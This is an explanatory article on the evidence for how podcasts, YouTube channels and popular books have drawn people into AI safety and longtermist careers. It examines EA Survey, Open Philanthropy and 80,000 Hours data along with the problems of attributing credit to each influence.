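# Podcasts, YouTube channels and popular books as routes into AI safety and longtermism: the evidence on careers

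## The works, their audience and the steps from first contact to a job

Many people who work to make advanced AI safer, or to protect the long-term future in other ways, trace their choice of career to something they read, heard or watched. The works they name range from a 1972 essay about famine to YouTube videos from 2025. Most came out of one movement or fed into it.

Effective altruism (EA), a name that dates from 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members give money or choose jobs on the principle that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, wherever they live. In the early years, that often meant malaria nets and other help for very poor people. Longtermism, a word coined around 2017 by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority,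 often by reducing the risk of human extinction. AI safety covers research, policy and related work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes career paths including technical research, governance and policy, security, hardware and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing other people into the field.

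People often moved from effective altruism to longtermism and AI safety by applying the same reasoning. Effective altruists compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects, how much extra effort could achieve, and how few people already work on it. Someone who accepts that a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour will find it hard to say why a stranger born in 2200 should matter less, and future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. By this reasoning, extinction looks worse than almost anything else, and few people were working to prevent it. Ord then estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, well above any other single risk he considered. Critics dispute each step of this argument (many doubt that anyone can predict the effects of their actions so far ahead), but plenty of people accepted all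 of it. Surveys of the movement suggest that about 60% of longtermists had previously prioritised another cause.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and in 2025 it turned its main effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all of the tasks people can do. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. Anyone who agrees can worry about AI for the sake of people alive today, without having a view about the distant future. So some people now come to AI safety directly, without passing through effective altruism. They are harder to count, because the largest surveys on the subject cover people in the movement.

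### The main works in order

- 1972 to 2015: Peter Singer, a moral philosopher, wrote the essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) and the books *Animal Liberation* (1975), *The Life You Can Save* (2009) and *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015).
- 2006 to 2015: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, blogged about reasoning and AI, from 2009 on his forum LessWrong, and serialised a fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010 to 2015).
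- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, on why machines much cleverer than people might escape human control.
- 2015: MacAskill published *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism.
- 2017: Robert Miles, a science communicator whom Clearer Thinking, an interview podcast, later had as a guest, started his own YouTube channel on AI safety.
- June 2017: The 80,000 Hours Podcast began with 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, an interview about careers in AI policy.
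- 2020: Ord published *The Precipice*, on the risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.
- August 2022: MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, the case for longtermism for general readers.
- July 2025: 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel with Aric Floyd as host, whose first long video was about *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

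Most of the evidence predates the last book on the list, a revised version of 80,000 Hours' online career guide that Penguin Random House scheduled for May 2026.

Several of these works have little or nothing to do with AI. Singer's essay is about famine relief, and *Doing Good Better* is mostly about giving and careers. People in AI safety can still truthfully credit them because of the chain of argument above, so a survey that asked only about books on AI would miss their influence. The works' influence is also hard to separate from that of organisations. MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours, which produces both the 80,000 Hours podcast and AI in Context. A listener who owes a career to the podcast might reasonably tick "podcast", "80,000 Hours" or both on a questionnaire.

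The audience is large relative to the field but a tiny share of the public. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 95% of college graduates had never heard of it. People who enter the field tend to encounter its ideas young. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a 2020 survey of about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. They first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and 9% did so at 16 or younger.

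### From hearing of the ideas to working on them

A person may pass through six steps: hearing of the ideas, taking them seriously, meeting others, training, applying, and working. The order varies, and some people skip steps.

People can take years to go from hearing of the ideas to taking them seriously. A familiar story in effective altruism is that someone joins to help fund malaria nets, thinks the talk of dangerous AI is silly, and is persuaded only after hearing it for a long time. That person's first exposure (the source from which they first heard of the ideas) may have contained nothing about AI.

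People often meet others in the field at university groups and conferences. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) records what she learned from one-on-one conversations, mostly at an effective altruism conference in Oxford that September. She summarized the advice as doing things, ideally with other people, because newcomers have to revise their views quickly and working with others speeds that up. This is one newcomer's account, but it shows how someone who has already found the field can use conversations to get reactions to their plans from people who have tried something similar.

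*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists courses, fellowships, residencies and policy programmes that accept people from outside the usual academic and company pipelines. Most explicitly do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. Programmes run once or twice a year and have short application windows, so people who miss one must wait for the next round. This lengthens the gap between hearing a podcast episode and getting a job, so people have to recall the episode after a longer time.

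The numbers fall steeply between first contact and a job. In 2024 the 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits. The organisation received 9,444 applications for career advice calls and held 1,317 calls, and it knows of 142 people who landed an opportunity that year through its job board. Nobody followed a single group of people through these stages. Visits include repeat visits, people can use the job board without speaking to an adviser, and many of the positions were outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours also thinks the true number of placements from the board could be up to three times the number it can trace. Even at three times that number, there were more than 15,000 visits for every placement. A work can therefore introduce many people to the ideas but lead few of them to careers, and it is hard to tell from audience size alone whether this has happened.

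An invented case shows why credit is so hard to assign. Hanna is studying physics in 2021 when she hears a philosopher on a general-interest podcast talking about how much good a person can do with a career. She enjoys it but doesn't act on it. That autumn she mentions the interview to her flatmate Jonas, who goes to the university's effective altruism group, and he lends her *The Precipice*. She reads the chapter on AI, disagrees with it, and argues with him about it for most of the winter, until she realizes she has changed her mind. In 2022 she takes an eight-week online course on AI safety, where she completes a small project and meets half a dozen people looking for the same kind of work. She applies for a research fellowship, is rejected, and gets in the next round. In 2024 a safety research group hires her.

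Hanna could give several correct answers when surveyed about what brought her to AI safety. If asked where she first heard of the ideas, she would name the podcast. If asked to tick every contributing factor, she would tick the podcast, the friend, the book and the course. If she could name only the most important one, she would probably say Jonas, though she might well say the book if she had recommended *The Precipice* to someone that week.

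It is harder to tell what would have happened without the podcast, and Hanna herself may not know. She shared a kitchen with Jonas, so he might have brought up the subject eventually, in which case the podcast saved her a few months. Or perhaps he only spoke up because she had mentioned the interview, and without it she would not have gone on to the book, the course or the job. She would remember the same events in either case.

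Credit of this kind also cannot be summed across influences. Suppose Hanna would have become a physicist if any one of the four influences had been missing. Then the podcast's producers, Jonas's student group, the publisher of *The Precipice* and the organisers of the course can each truthfully report one career that would not have happened without them, and a donor who totals the reports will count four careers instead of one. The total can also be too low. If either the book or the course would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each looks unnecessary, although she would never have made the switch if she had encountered neither.

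### The organisations behind the numbers

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from three organisations, and all three have something riding on the answers.

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Besides the podcast, the videos and the website, it runs the advice calls and the job board, and it matches candidates to employers. It has an obvious interest in looking influential. When it announced its book, it cited the EA Survey as evidence that it was the biggest single entry point into effective altruism, and said its career guide had led to hundreds and possibly thousands of changes of plan. It is fairly open about the slant in its own reporting, and warned readers that its review of 2023 to mid-2025 was more positive in tone than a longer version would have been. In the same review, it reported that it had spent $4.8 million on paid marketing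 over two and a half years, concluded that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and cut them back.

Rethink Priorities conducts the EA Survey and publishes the analysis, according to its *EA Survey 2024*. It is a research organisation that calls itself a "think-and-do tank" in *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025), a document for donors. The 2024 survey drew roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. Rethink Priorities' stake is less direct because it does not depend on the success of any one book or podcast, but it is still part of the movement. For its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, it worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, another of the movement's central organisations, to ask 25 people at a meeting what staff and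 money the movement needed.

The third organisation, the funder, began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*. On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving (2025). Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has supplied most of its money. The sums came to over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 13 grants to 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy listed come to about $39.4 million, of which about $10.6 million was for marketing. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $2.1 million for Rethink Priorities' research programmes, including the surveys, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2024).

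Open Philanthropy also ran the 2020 survey of longtermists that Rose wrote up, with the stated purpose of making better decisions about grants. Good results would justify money it had already spent, but if it fooled itself about what works it would waste future grants too, so it has a better reason than most to want an honest answer. It also claims some credit for itself. As Coefficient Giving, it says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" by supporting researchers and organisations. That description is generous but partly justified, since a persuaded reader needs an employer with money to pay them, and few people in Hanna's position would think to name the donor behind their fellowship when surveyed about what got them involved.

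One funder has paid for a good part of the outreach and for some of the research that measures it. That is a reason to check who produced a figure and what they hoped to learn from it, though it does not make the figures false.

### Reach, reported importance and difference made

A book, podcast or channel can be assessed in three separate ways. Reach is how many people it got to, or how many hours they spent on it. Reported importance is how many people say it mattered to them. The difference made, or counterfactual influence, is how many careers would have gone differently without it.

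80,000 Hours has a figure of each kind, and the three differ widely. It estimates that people spent 578,733 hours with its content in 2024. In that year's EA Survey, 59% of respondents named it as important for getting them involved in effective altruism. The figure closest to measuring a difference made is from its matching service, which sends employers lists of promising candidates. After 491 searches since 2023, the service had learned of 24 placements in which the search made some difference to the outcome. Such a service can at least ask employers whether they would have found the candidate anyway. With a podcast or book, the person best placed to guess whether it made a difference is usually the listener or reader, often years later.

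## How surveys trace a career back to a book, podcast or video

To find out whether a book or podcast made a difference, researchers have mostly asked its readers and listeners. How they ask strongly affects which works appear important.

### Where people first heard

Every EA Survey since 2014 has included a question about where people first heard of effective altruism. Respondents pick one option from a list, such as a personal contact, a podcast or 80,000 Hours, or write in something else. Hanna, the physics student in the invented case, would be right to pick the podcast even if she had forgotten the interview within a week and Jonas had talked her into effective altruism a year later. Researchers learn from her answer what came first, but they need another question to find out whether it had any effect on her.

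The options also overlap. In 2024, some people who picked "personal contact" explained that a friend had sent them to 80,000 Hours or to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which each had their own box. An organiser from EA Estonia wondered which box the group's members would tick. Most join through an introductory course that the group advertises on Facebook. About a third of participants come because a friend suggested it, and the reading includes articles from 80,000 Hours. Members could reasonably tick any of five boxes, so a low figure for books or podcasts may partly reflect many people ticking another box that was also accurate.

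Rethink Priorities reads the written answers to clear up some of this, and in 2024 it moved 64 of the 170 "other" answers into an existing category. Trends over time are harder to measure because the list of categories has changed. For example, "podcast" was added later.

### Everything that mattered

Rethink Priorities also asks which factors were important for getting involved, and lets people tick as many as they like. In 2024, those who ticked anything ticked 3.73 factors on average. Allowing several answers better reflects how people change their minds, but every tick counts equally. If Jonas did nine-tenths of the persuading and a podcast did the rest, Hanna can still only give them one tick each. That year 59% ticked 80,000 Hours, but this isn't its share of the credit, because the percentages for all factors add up to far more than 100. Newer members also tick fewer factors, since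 they have had less time to come across important ones.

The wording of a question can change the figures a lot. The 2024 survey also asked which factors had most influenced a person's own ability to do good, and 80,000 Hours reported that its share on that question was 34%. Both figures can be accurate, because what got a person involved may differ from what most helped them do good. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the question about doing good had separate options for the 80,000 Hours website, which 37.1% chose, and its podcast, which 20.6% chose. The question about getting involved had a single option for the whole organisation, which about half of respondents chose. Only the question about doing good measures the podcast separately, and adding its two shares together would double-count people who chose both.

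Adding a new answer option can also reduce how many people choose an existing one. The share choosing "the online EA community" dropped noticeably in 2024, probably because the survey listed the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as a separate option for the first time.

### Life stories

Open-ended questions let people describe the order of events and how one led to another. In its 2020 survey of people in or near longtermist work, Open Philanthropy asked respondents for an "origin story" of one or two paragraphs and for how they first learned of the ideas. Rose read all the answers and gave each person up to three tags for their first exposure. About 15% needed more than one tag, usually because they could not remember which source came first or had found two at about the same time.

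Tagging is difficult when a friend recommended the book. If a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing, and the person loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. If the friend had contributed a lot to the experience, Rose credited the friend. Rose reasoned that anyone could have made the recommendation but no other book could have replaced that one, though he conceded that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent". Another person played some part in 36% of first exposures, but only about 26% got the tag for personal contact, so a stricter or looser coder could have moved a tenth of the sample between friends and media.

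Even in a detailed career story, the person telling it decides which influences mattered most. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected several such stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), and admits to some cherry-picking. One comes from Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he named people who were already thinking about AI safety, personal grants, a research training programme called MATS, and the donors who backed Apollo. He did not mention the book. He might well have named it if asked about his first exposure to AI safety, but it would not have appeared in a ranking of his top influences.

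### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The life stories were a small part of a long questionnaire. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had helped people with especially promising careers in longtermist work, mostly in AI, biosecurity and building the movement itself. Its staff asked advisers in those fields to suggest people they had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. Advisers were to suggest someone only if they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being magically blocked from the field. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

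Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey that took perhaps three hours, offered each of them $200, and got answers from 217 between September and November 2020. That response rate, about 90%, is high for such a long survey, so refusals are unlikely to have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite could have distorted them more.

Staff and advisers also gave each respondent a weight, their best guess at how much good the person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these guesses were rough, and people who had spent longer in the field tended to get higher ones. Weighting shifts credit towards whatever helped a small number of highly rated people. OpenAI, for example, scored much higher with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and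 to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. The weighted figures make sense for a grantmaker if the guesses are reasonably accurate, but the unweighted ones are a better starting point for working out how many careers trace back to a podcast.

Respondents first brainstormed everything since age 11 that had raised the good they expected to do above what was normal for people of similar ability and background. They chose the four biggest factors, then rated a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion platforms and named the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy built four measures from these answers.

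| Measure | What respondents did | List supplied? | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text mentions | Brainstormed anything that had helped | No | Any mention, however small the effect |
| Top factors | Chose four factors from their own brainstorm | No | Only the largest effects |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 influences | Yes | Effects of every size, on a fixed scale |
| Top influences | Named up to three of the 34 | Yes | Only the largest effects |

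For impact points, "slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with −1, −3 and −10 for the matching degrees of hindrance. People could use "helped a lot" at most three times. If someone ticked two answers for the same influence, Open Philanthropy took the average, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. Write $v_{ij}$ for the score that person $i$ gave influence $j$, and $w_i$ for that person's weight. The influence's share of all the points is then

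$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i w_i v_{ik}}$$

where the bottom line adds up the points of every influence, including the ones people wrote in. The unweighted version sets every $w_i$ to 1.

Suppose a book helped five people a lot and a podcast helped fifty people slightly, and everyone has a weight of 1. The book scores 5 × 10 = 50 and the podcast scores 50 × 1 = 50. When the same people name their top three influences, the book gets five mentions and the podcast probably gets none, because most of them will have three influences that helped more than slightly. In the free-text count, the podcast could get fifty mentions to the book's five if everyone remembers it. The tie in points also depends on Open Philanthropy's choice of 10 points for "helped a lot". If it had chosen 5, the podcast would have scored twice as much as the book.

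Which result to trust depends largely on whether the small effects people report are real. Open Philanthropy described, without fully endorsing, a sceptical view that people overrate minor episodes when they tell the story of their lives, so only the largest effects are likely to be real. On this view, the rankings by top factors and top influences are more reliable. But if the small effects are real, those rankings badly undervalue a podcast that slightly influences many people.

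Prompted answers, which people chose from a supplied list, also differed from unprompted ones, which they came up with themselves. Open Philanthropy itself ranked 1st or 2nd on the prompted measures and 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones, while local and student groups fell from 1st or joint 1st unprompted to 4th or 7th prompted. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, work or platform among their top four factors, then preferring another from the list that they had left out of those four.

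Open Philanthropy suspected that some people, when asked whether a listed item had helped them, answered the easier question of whether they liked it. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, a major funder, could see who had given each answer, and some may have credited it for its grants to other items on the list. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own place in the ranking. A list can also remind people of something they had forgotten, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether answers given with or without a list were more accurate overall. It recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. That seems a sensible default, though a work that does well only when people see its name deserves some suspicion.

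The questionnaire also included a question about whether some other event would have had a similar effect if a chosen factor had been absent. This question comes much closer to measuring counterfactual influence, but none of the four measures uses the answers.

The funder ran a similar survey of 329 people in 2023, again asking them to name their top four influences without giving them a list. According to Bergal, 60% named a programme or organisation that the funder's own team was supporting. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a figure of over 60%, from a survey by the same funder, as evidence that such projects helped the field to grow. Bergal is more cautious, because the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit and train people for the field, and because respondents may have had funded projects in mind when the funder was asking. The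 share would probably be lower in a sample of the whole field.

### 80,000 Hours' plan changes

Open Philanthropy asked people what had influenced them, while 80,000 Hours asked its users about its own influence. In an early 2014 survey, 80,000 Hours asked users whether engaging with it had caused them to significantly change their career plans, and added "Please be brutally honest." Of the 205 who answered, 66 said yes and 139 said no.

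Staff then counted someone as having made a significant plan change if the person had raised or lowered the probability of pursuing some mission, cause or next step by at least 20 percentage points and attributed this to 80,000 Hours, and if the attribution was plausible. A person who went from 55% to 75% likely to choose medical school would count. The survey had not asked for probabilities, so staff had to work from a few sentences about what each person had intended before and after. They removed five of the yes answers as too slight or too vague and added four other people, two of whom had decided to give much more money away, for a total of 65, although the same write-up also gives the total as 63 and 64. In the next year's survey, described in 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), 85 of 218 people said yes. Staff removed 13 whom they had counted the year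 before and 18 whose answers did not meet the definition, leaving 54.

People who change their career plans may never act on them. Of the people 80,000 Hours counted in 2014 as having changed their plans, 28 (44%) had already taken significant steps, such as starting a new job. Another eight had taken small steps and two had run into difficulties. The rest said it was too early or left the question blank.

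80,000 Hours advertised the 2014 survey to its own members, newsletter readers and social media followers, with a $100 prize draw, and staff wrote to about 20 people individually. The 32% figure for those who said yes therefore can't be generalized to all readers. But 22 people gave online reading as the only significant cause of their change, which suggests that reading alone is sometimes enough.

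80,000 Hours later tried to account for how much each change mattered. According to notes to its 2018 review, it sorted changes into categories worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely the change was to happen anyway and how much more good the person would do as a result. A score of 100 might go to someone who became an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. A score of 10 often went to someone with roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting that far.

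Unlike a tick-box question, this method requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Caleb W, a government policy adviser in New Zealand, was already committed to reducing existential risk when he asked 80,000 Hours for advice in 2017. He went on to a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University, and thought there was less than a 50% chance he would have been on that path without the advice. He would probably still have had the same goal, so the advice may mainly have changed how he pursued it. When two groups are both necessary for a change, the method gives each full credit, as in Hanna's case. 80,000 Hours knew about this problem but had not found a better system.

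The totals depend heavily on very few people. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 1,986 changes worth 1 point and only 21 worth 100 or more, and it thought the larger changes made up about 70% of its impact. Total points fell by 23% in 2018 even though the number of changes worth 100 rose from two to ten, mainly because the only change ever worth 1,000 had come the year before. 80,000 Hours also recorded fewer small changes, mostly, it said, because it had decided to look for them less. It had removed several prominent appeals from its website, and the number of people filling in its surveys dropped from 6,680 to 3,909.

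The importance of reading also depends on where staff set the threshold. In 2018, 54% of people with changes worth 10 said that online research had been the most significant cause. Only two of the 13 people with changes worth 100 in 2017 and 2018 said the same, and most of the others named advice or a conversation. Thirteen people are too few to settle anything, but judging a website or podcast by the most dramatic cases alone may understate its influence.

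80,000 Hours came to trust these figures less. In a December 2019 entry in *Our mistakes*, it says it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes". It switched to case studies, which it used to estimate how many extra years of valuable work it had brought about. It also began counting people who had taken a different job or graduate course and would have had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without its help. In 2022, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Of those, 266 met the new test, and staff picked out 19 as the most impressive cases.

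The case studies took hundreds of hours, and two raters often disagreed about the same person. 80,000 Hours puts little weight on the estimates because it finds counterfactuals and response rates hard to judge. Its staff also conducted most of the interviews, though it has tried outside interviewers, and people may find it hard to tell staff that their organisation made no difference.

### Who answers, and when

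People who read *Superintelligence*, dismissed it and went into unrelated careers do not fill in surveys about AI safety. Rose acknowledged this survivorship bias, describing the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". Suppose 10,000 people hear a podcast, 100 people take a course, and 20 from each group end up in the field. A survey of the field would count 20 from each. It would count the same 20 listeners even if the podcast had also put off 500 people who would otherwise have joined.

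Surveys tend to miss people who joined and later left. Comparisons of the 2019 and 2020 EA Surveys suggest that people who came in through podcasts between about 2014 and 2017 may have been dropping out, while the share who came in through personal contacts held steadier. This is weak evidence, since one source's share can fall just because another's has risen. If the pattern is real, podcasts brought in more people than a later survey would suggest. The EA Survey also reaches highly engaged people more easily than casual ones, and Rethink Priorities cannot correct for this by weighting because nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement.

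Respondents also have to remember events from years before. On average, Open Philanthropy's respondents had first heard of the ideas in 2015, five years before the survey. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with changes worth 10 in 2018 how they had first found the organisation, and four did not remember. A long argument with a friend is probably easier to recall than one podcast episode among dozens, so surveys may undercount podcasts, though none of these surveys tested this.

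Newcomers take time to become known to the people who run surveys. Open Philanthropy's advisers tended to notice people two to four years after those people first met the ideas, and Rose thought most of the effects in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. This probably explains why only about 2% of respondents named a podcast as their first exposure, compared with about 7% in that year's EA Survey. Podcasts brought an unusual number of people into the movement in 2020, and hardly any of them could have come to an adviser's attention by that autumn. 80,000 Hours found a similar delay. After joining its newsletter, people typically took about a year to report any change of plan and two more years to reach a rating of 100. Even Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, so none of these surveys could have measured the effect of a channel like AI in Context, which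 started in 2025.

Referral bias arises when an organisation sends its audience to a survey that measures the organisation's influence. In 2024, 80,000 Hours sent 18.5% of the EA Survey's respondents and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten sent 14.6%. Rethink Priorities recalculated the results without the respondents each had sent.

| Source and question | All respondents | Without the source's own referrals |
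|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, first exposure | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| 80,000 Hours, important factor | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten, first exposure | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Astral Codex Ten, important factor | 25.4% | 16.8% |

80,000 Hours remained the most common important factor but fell from second to third place as a first exposure. The blog lost almost half its share of first exposures. Removing its readers also lowered GiveWell's share as an important factor from 34.2% to 31.5% and raised that of EA groups from 30.6% to 33.4%.

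Rethink Priorities has warned that this kind of check may overcorrect. People who came in through 80,000 Hours are especially likely to read its emails, so removing everyone who followed its link to the survey also removes many people it influenced. The figures imply that roughly 35% of the people it sent had first heard of effective altruism through it, three times the share among everyone else. If people like them make up 18.5% of the movement, as they did of the sample, 15.8% is the right figure for the share of the movement that first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. If they make up 10%, the figure should be about 14%. The true proportion is unknown and could even be above 18.5%, in which case 15.8% is too low.

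## How much credit people give to media, organisations and personal contact

In the 2024 EA Survey, personal contact was the most common way people first heard of effective altruism (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and books, articles and blog posts combined (12.7%). When people could select everything that had helped them get involved, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact. These are probably the latest figures available, since Rethink Priorities was still releasing results from the 2024 survey in early 2026.

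In the table below, "about" marks a rounded estimate from the shares or counts for particular groups of respondents.

| Source | First exposure | Important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45.0% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Book | about 6% | about 28% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 30.6% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| Podcast | about 7% | about 20% |
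| LessWrong | about 6% | about 20% |
| GiveWell | about 4% | 34.2% |

Books alone accounted for less than 12.7% of first exposures, because only half of the 220 people who gave details about their book, article or blog post meant a book. TED talks accounted for about 3% and other videos for about 2%.

Counting only first exposures would miss most of the credit people give to books and podcasts, as the gap between the two columns shows. About 28% of people credit a book with helping to get them involved, but only about 6% first heard of effective altruism from one. So most people who credit a book had already come across the ideas somewhere else, as Hanna had when Jonas lent her *The Precipice*. The figure for podcasts is 20%, and at least 13 of those percentage points must come from people who first heard elsewhere.

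"Personal contact" mostly means contact with someone the person knows. Of the 201 people who described the contact, 35% mentioned a friend and 17% a relative or partner. But 13% named a particular individual, usually someone well known in the movement, and some of those cases may be more like hearing a speaker than talking to a friend.

### After people get involved

Books and podcasts get less credit for what happens later. The 2024 survey's question about doing good covered only the previous 12 months. Personal contact got 42.3%, books about 12%, and podcasts other than 80,000 Hours' own about 6%. In 2020, when Rethink Priorities set no time limit but allowed only three answers, books got 21.5% and personal contact 38.7%. The time limit probably explains much of the difference, because most people read a given book once, while a friend or colleague can be useful every year.

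Personal contact also seems to matter more for whether people stay involved. In 2020 most respondents had had significant contact with the 80,000 Hours website and podcast in the past year, but many said it had not affected how likely they were to stay. Personal contact was the only item on the list that more than half of all respondents said had made them more or less likely to stay.

Local groups also received a lot of credit, considering how few people they reach. In the discussion of Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, the survey team pointed out that many more people in the movement had read a book about effective altruism than had attended a local group, yet more credited groups than books with getting them involved. This doesn't show that groups are more persuasive than books, because people rarely attend a student effective altruism society unless the idea already appeals to them,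 while plenty of people pick up a book out of curiosity or get one as a present.

### How the shares have changed since 2014

In 2014, LessWrong was by far the largest source of first exposures, at 39.1%. By 2024 its share had fallen to about 6%. Over the same period, 80,000 Hours rose from between 3% and 5% to almost 16%, and local and university groups rose from 3% to about 8%. Personal contact rose from about 15% to 22.6% in 2022, then fell to 17.9%.

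Answers about what mattered changed in a similar way. The share crediting LessWrong fell from 44.1% in 2014 to around 20% by 2017 and has stayed there, while the share crediting 80,000 Hours tripled from about 20%. The share crediting personal contact stayed near 30% until 2020 and then jumped.

These are shares of respondents, who numbered just over 2,000 in 2020, more than 3,500 in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. 80,000 Hours' share of first exposures rose from 13.5% in 2022 to 15.8% in 2024, but the number of respondents this represented fell from roughly 470 to 290. GiveWell's share had dropped by 2022, although about as many respondents as before said they had come through it. The number who came through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, did fall. This was partly because its local chapters became effective altruism groups around 2017, so people who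 joined through them afterwards would have ticked a different box.

Astral Codex Ten's share rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but nearly all of the increase disappears when readers whom the blog sent to the 2024 survey are left out. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 figure may include such readers too.

Marketing spending may explain some of 80,000 Hours' growth. Its marketing budget rose from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022, and 24.6% of the newest members in the 2024 survey had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. But in 2022, most people who had come through 80,000 Hours said they had found it themselves, for example by searching online for "ethical careers". Few mentioned an advertisement, though Sleegers and Moss note that some of those searches may have led to a paid link.

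The share of people who first heard of effective altruism on a podcast rose and then fell. It was only 3% among 2020 survey respondents who got involved before 2017. The share was highest among people who joined between 2015 and 2022, and lower among those who joined later. Sam Harris's podcast accounted for much of the rise, so the fall may have more to do with that programme than with podcasts in general. The share for books, articles and blog posts has also fallen, to about 9% among the newest members.

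### Outreach and word of mouth

Rethink Priorities read 1,196 written answers from 2024 to work out how many people had first heard of effective altruism because someone in the movement was trying to spread it. It found that 31.2% had heard through active outreach, which covers advertisements, groups, talks and podcast appearances by prominent members. Another 24% had heard through passive outreach, where people came across something the movement had made, such as an article in search results, without anyone promoting it to them. The remaining 44.8% had heard in other ways, such as from a friend or a newspaper story by an outsider.

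Media can count as either active or passive outreach. Hearing MacAskill interviewed on a podcast counts as active, while finding his book in a shop counts as passive, even if the publisher paid to have it on the front table. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many cases were hard to classify.

The coding also covers only the immediate source that brought each person in. If a podcast wins over one listener and she tells three friends, the coding credits the podcast with one person and counts the three friends as involving no outreach. The 55.2% therefore probably underestimates the share of people whom outreach brought in, directly or through someone else.

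### People in longtermist careers

The 217 people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey were closer to the careers in question than the average member of the movement. Of the credit they gave to 34 listed influences, roughly 60–70% went to organisations, 20–30% to books, blogs and other written works, and 10–20% to groups and discussion platforms, depending on how credit was measured. Organisations' share was about ten percentage points higher when people named their top three influences from the list than on the other measures Open Philanthropy compared, and it did not know why.

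Those figures exclude friends and mentors because the list had no individuals on it. When respondents named their top four factors without a list, about 40% of the credit that Open Philanthropy could sort into categories went to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to written works and 10% to groups. Written works have a much smaller share here only because the credit is also divided among people. Without the 30% for people, works would have 15 of the remaining 70 points, or about 21%, which is within the earlier range.

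Even this leaves out most of the 867 top factors that respondents listed. Only about 38% were specific people or items from the list of 34. Another 11% were clearly connected to the movement but vaguer, such as "conversations with EAs". Most of the rest were things like a supportive family or an open mind. Written works make up roughly 6% of all 867 factors, or about 50 mentions. So 30%, 15% and 6% are all defensible estimates of how much credit writing gets, depending on which other factors are counted.

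The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer scored near the top on many of the measures, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Rose concluded that some individuals' writing had mattered to respondents as much as whole organisations, or more. The comparison favours the authors a little because it combines everything each of them wrote, which in Singer's case goes back to 1972. But Open Philanthropy also made no adjustment for cost, and an author usually costs less to support than an organisation.

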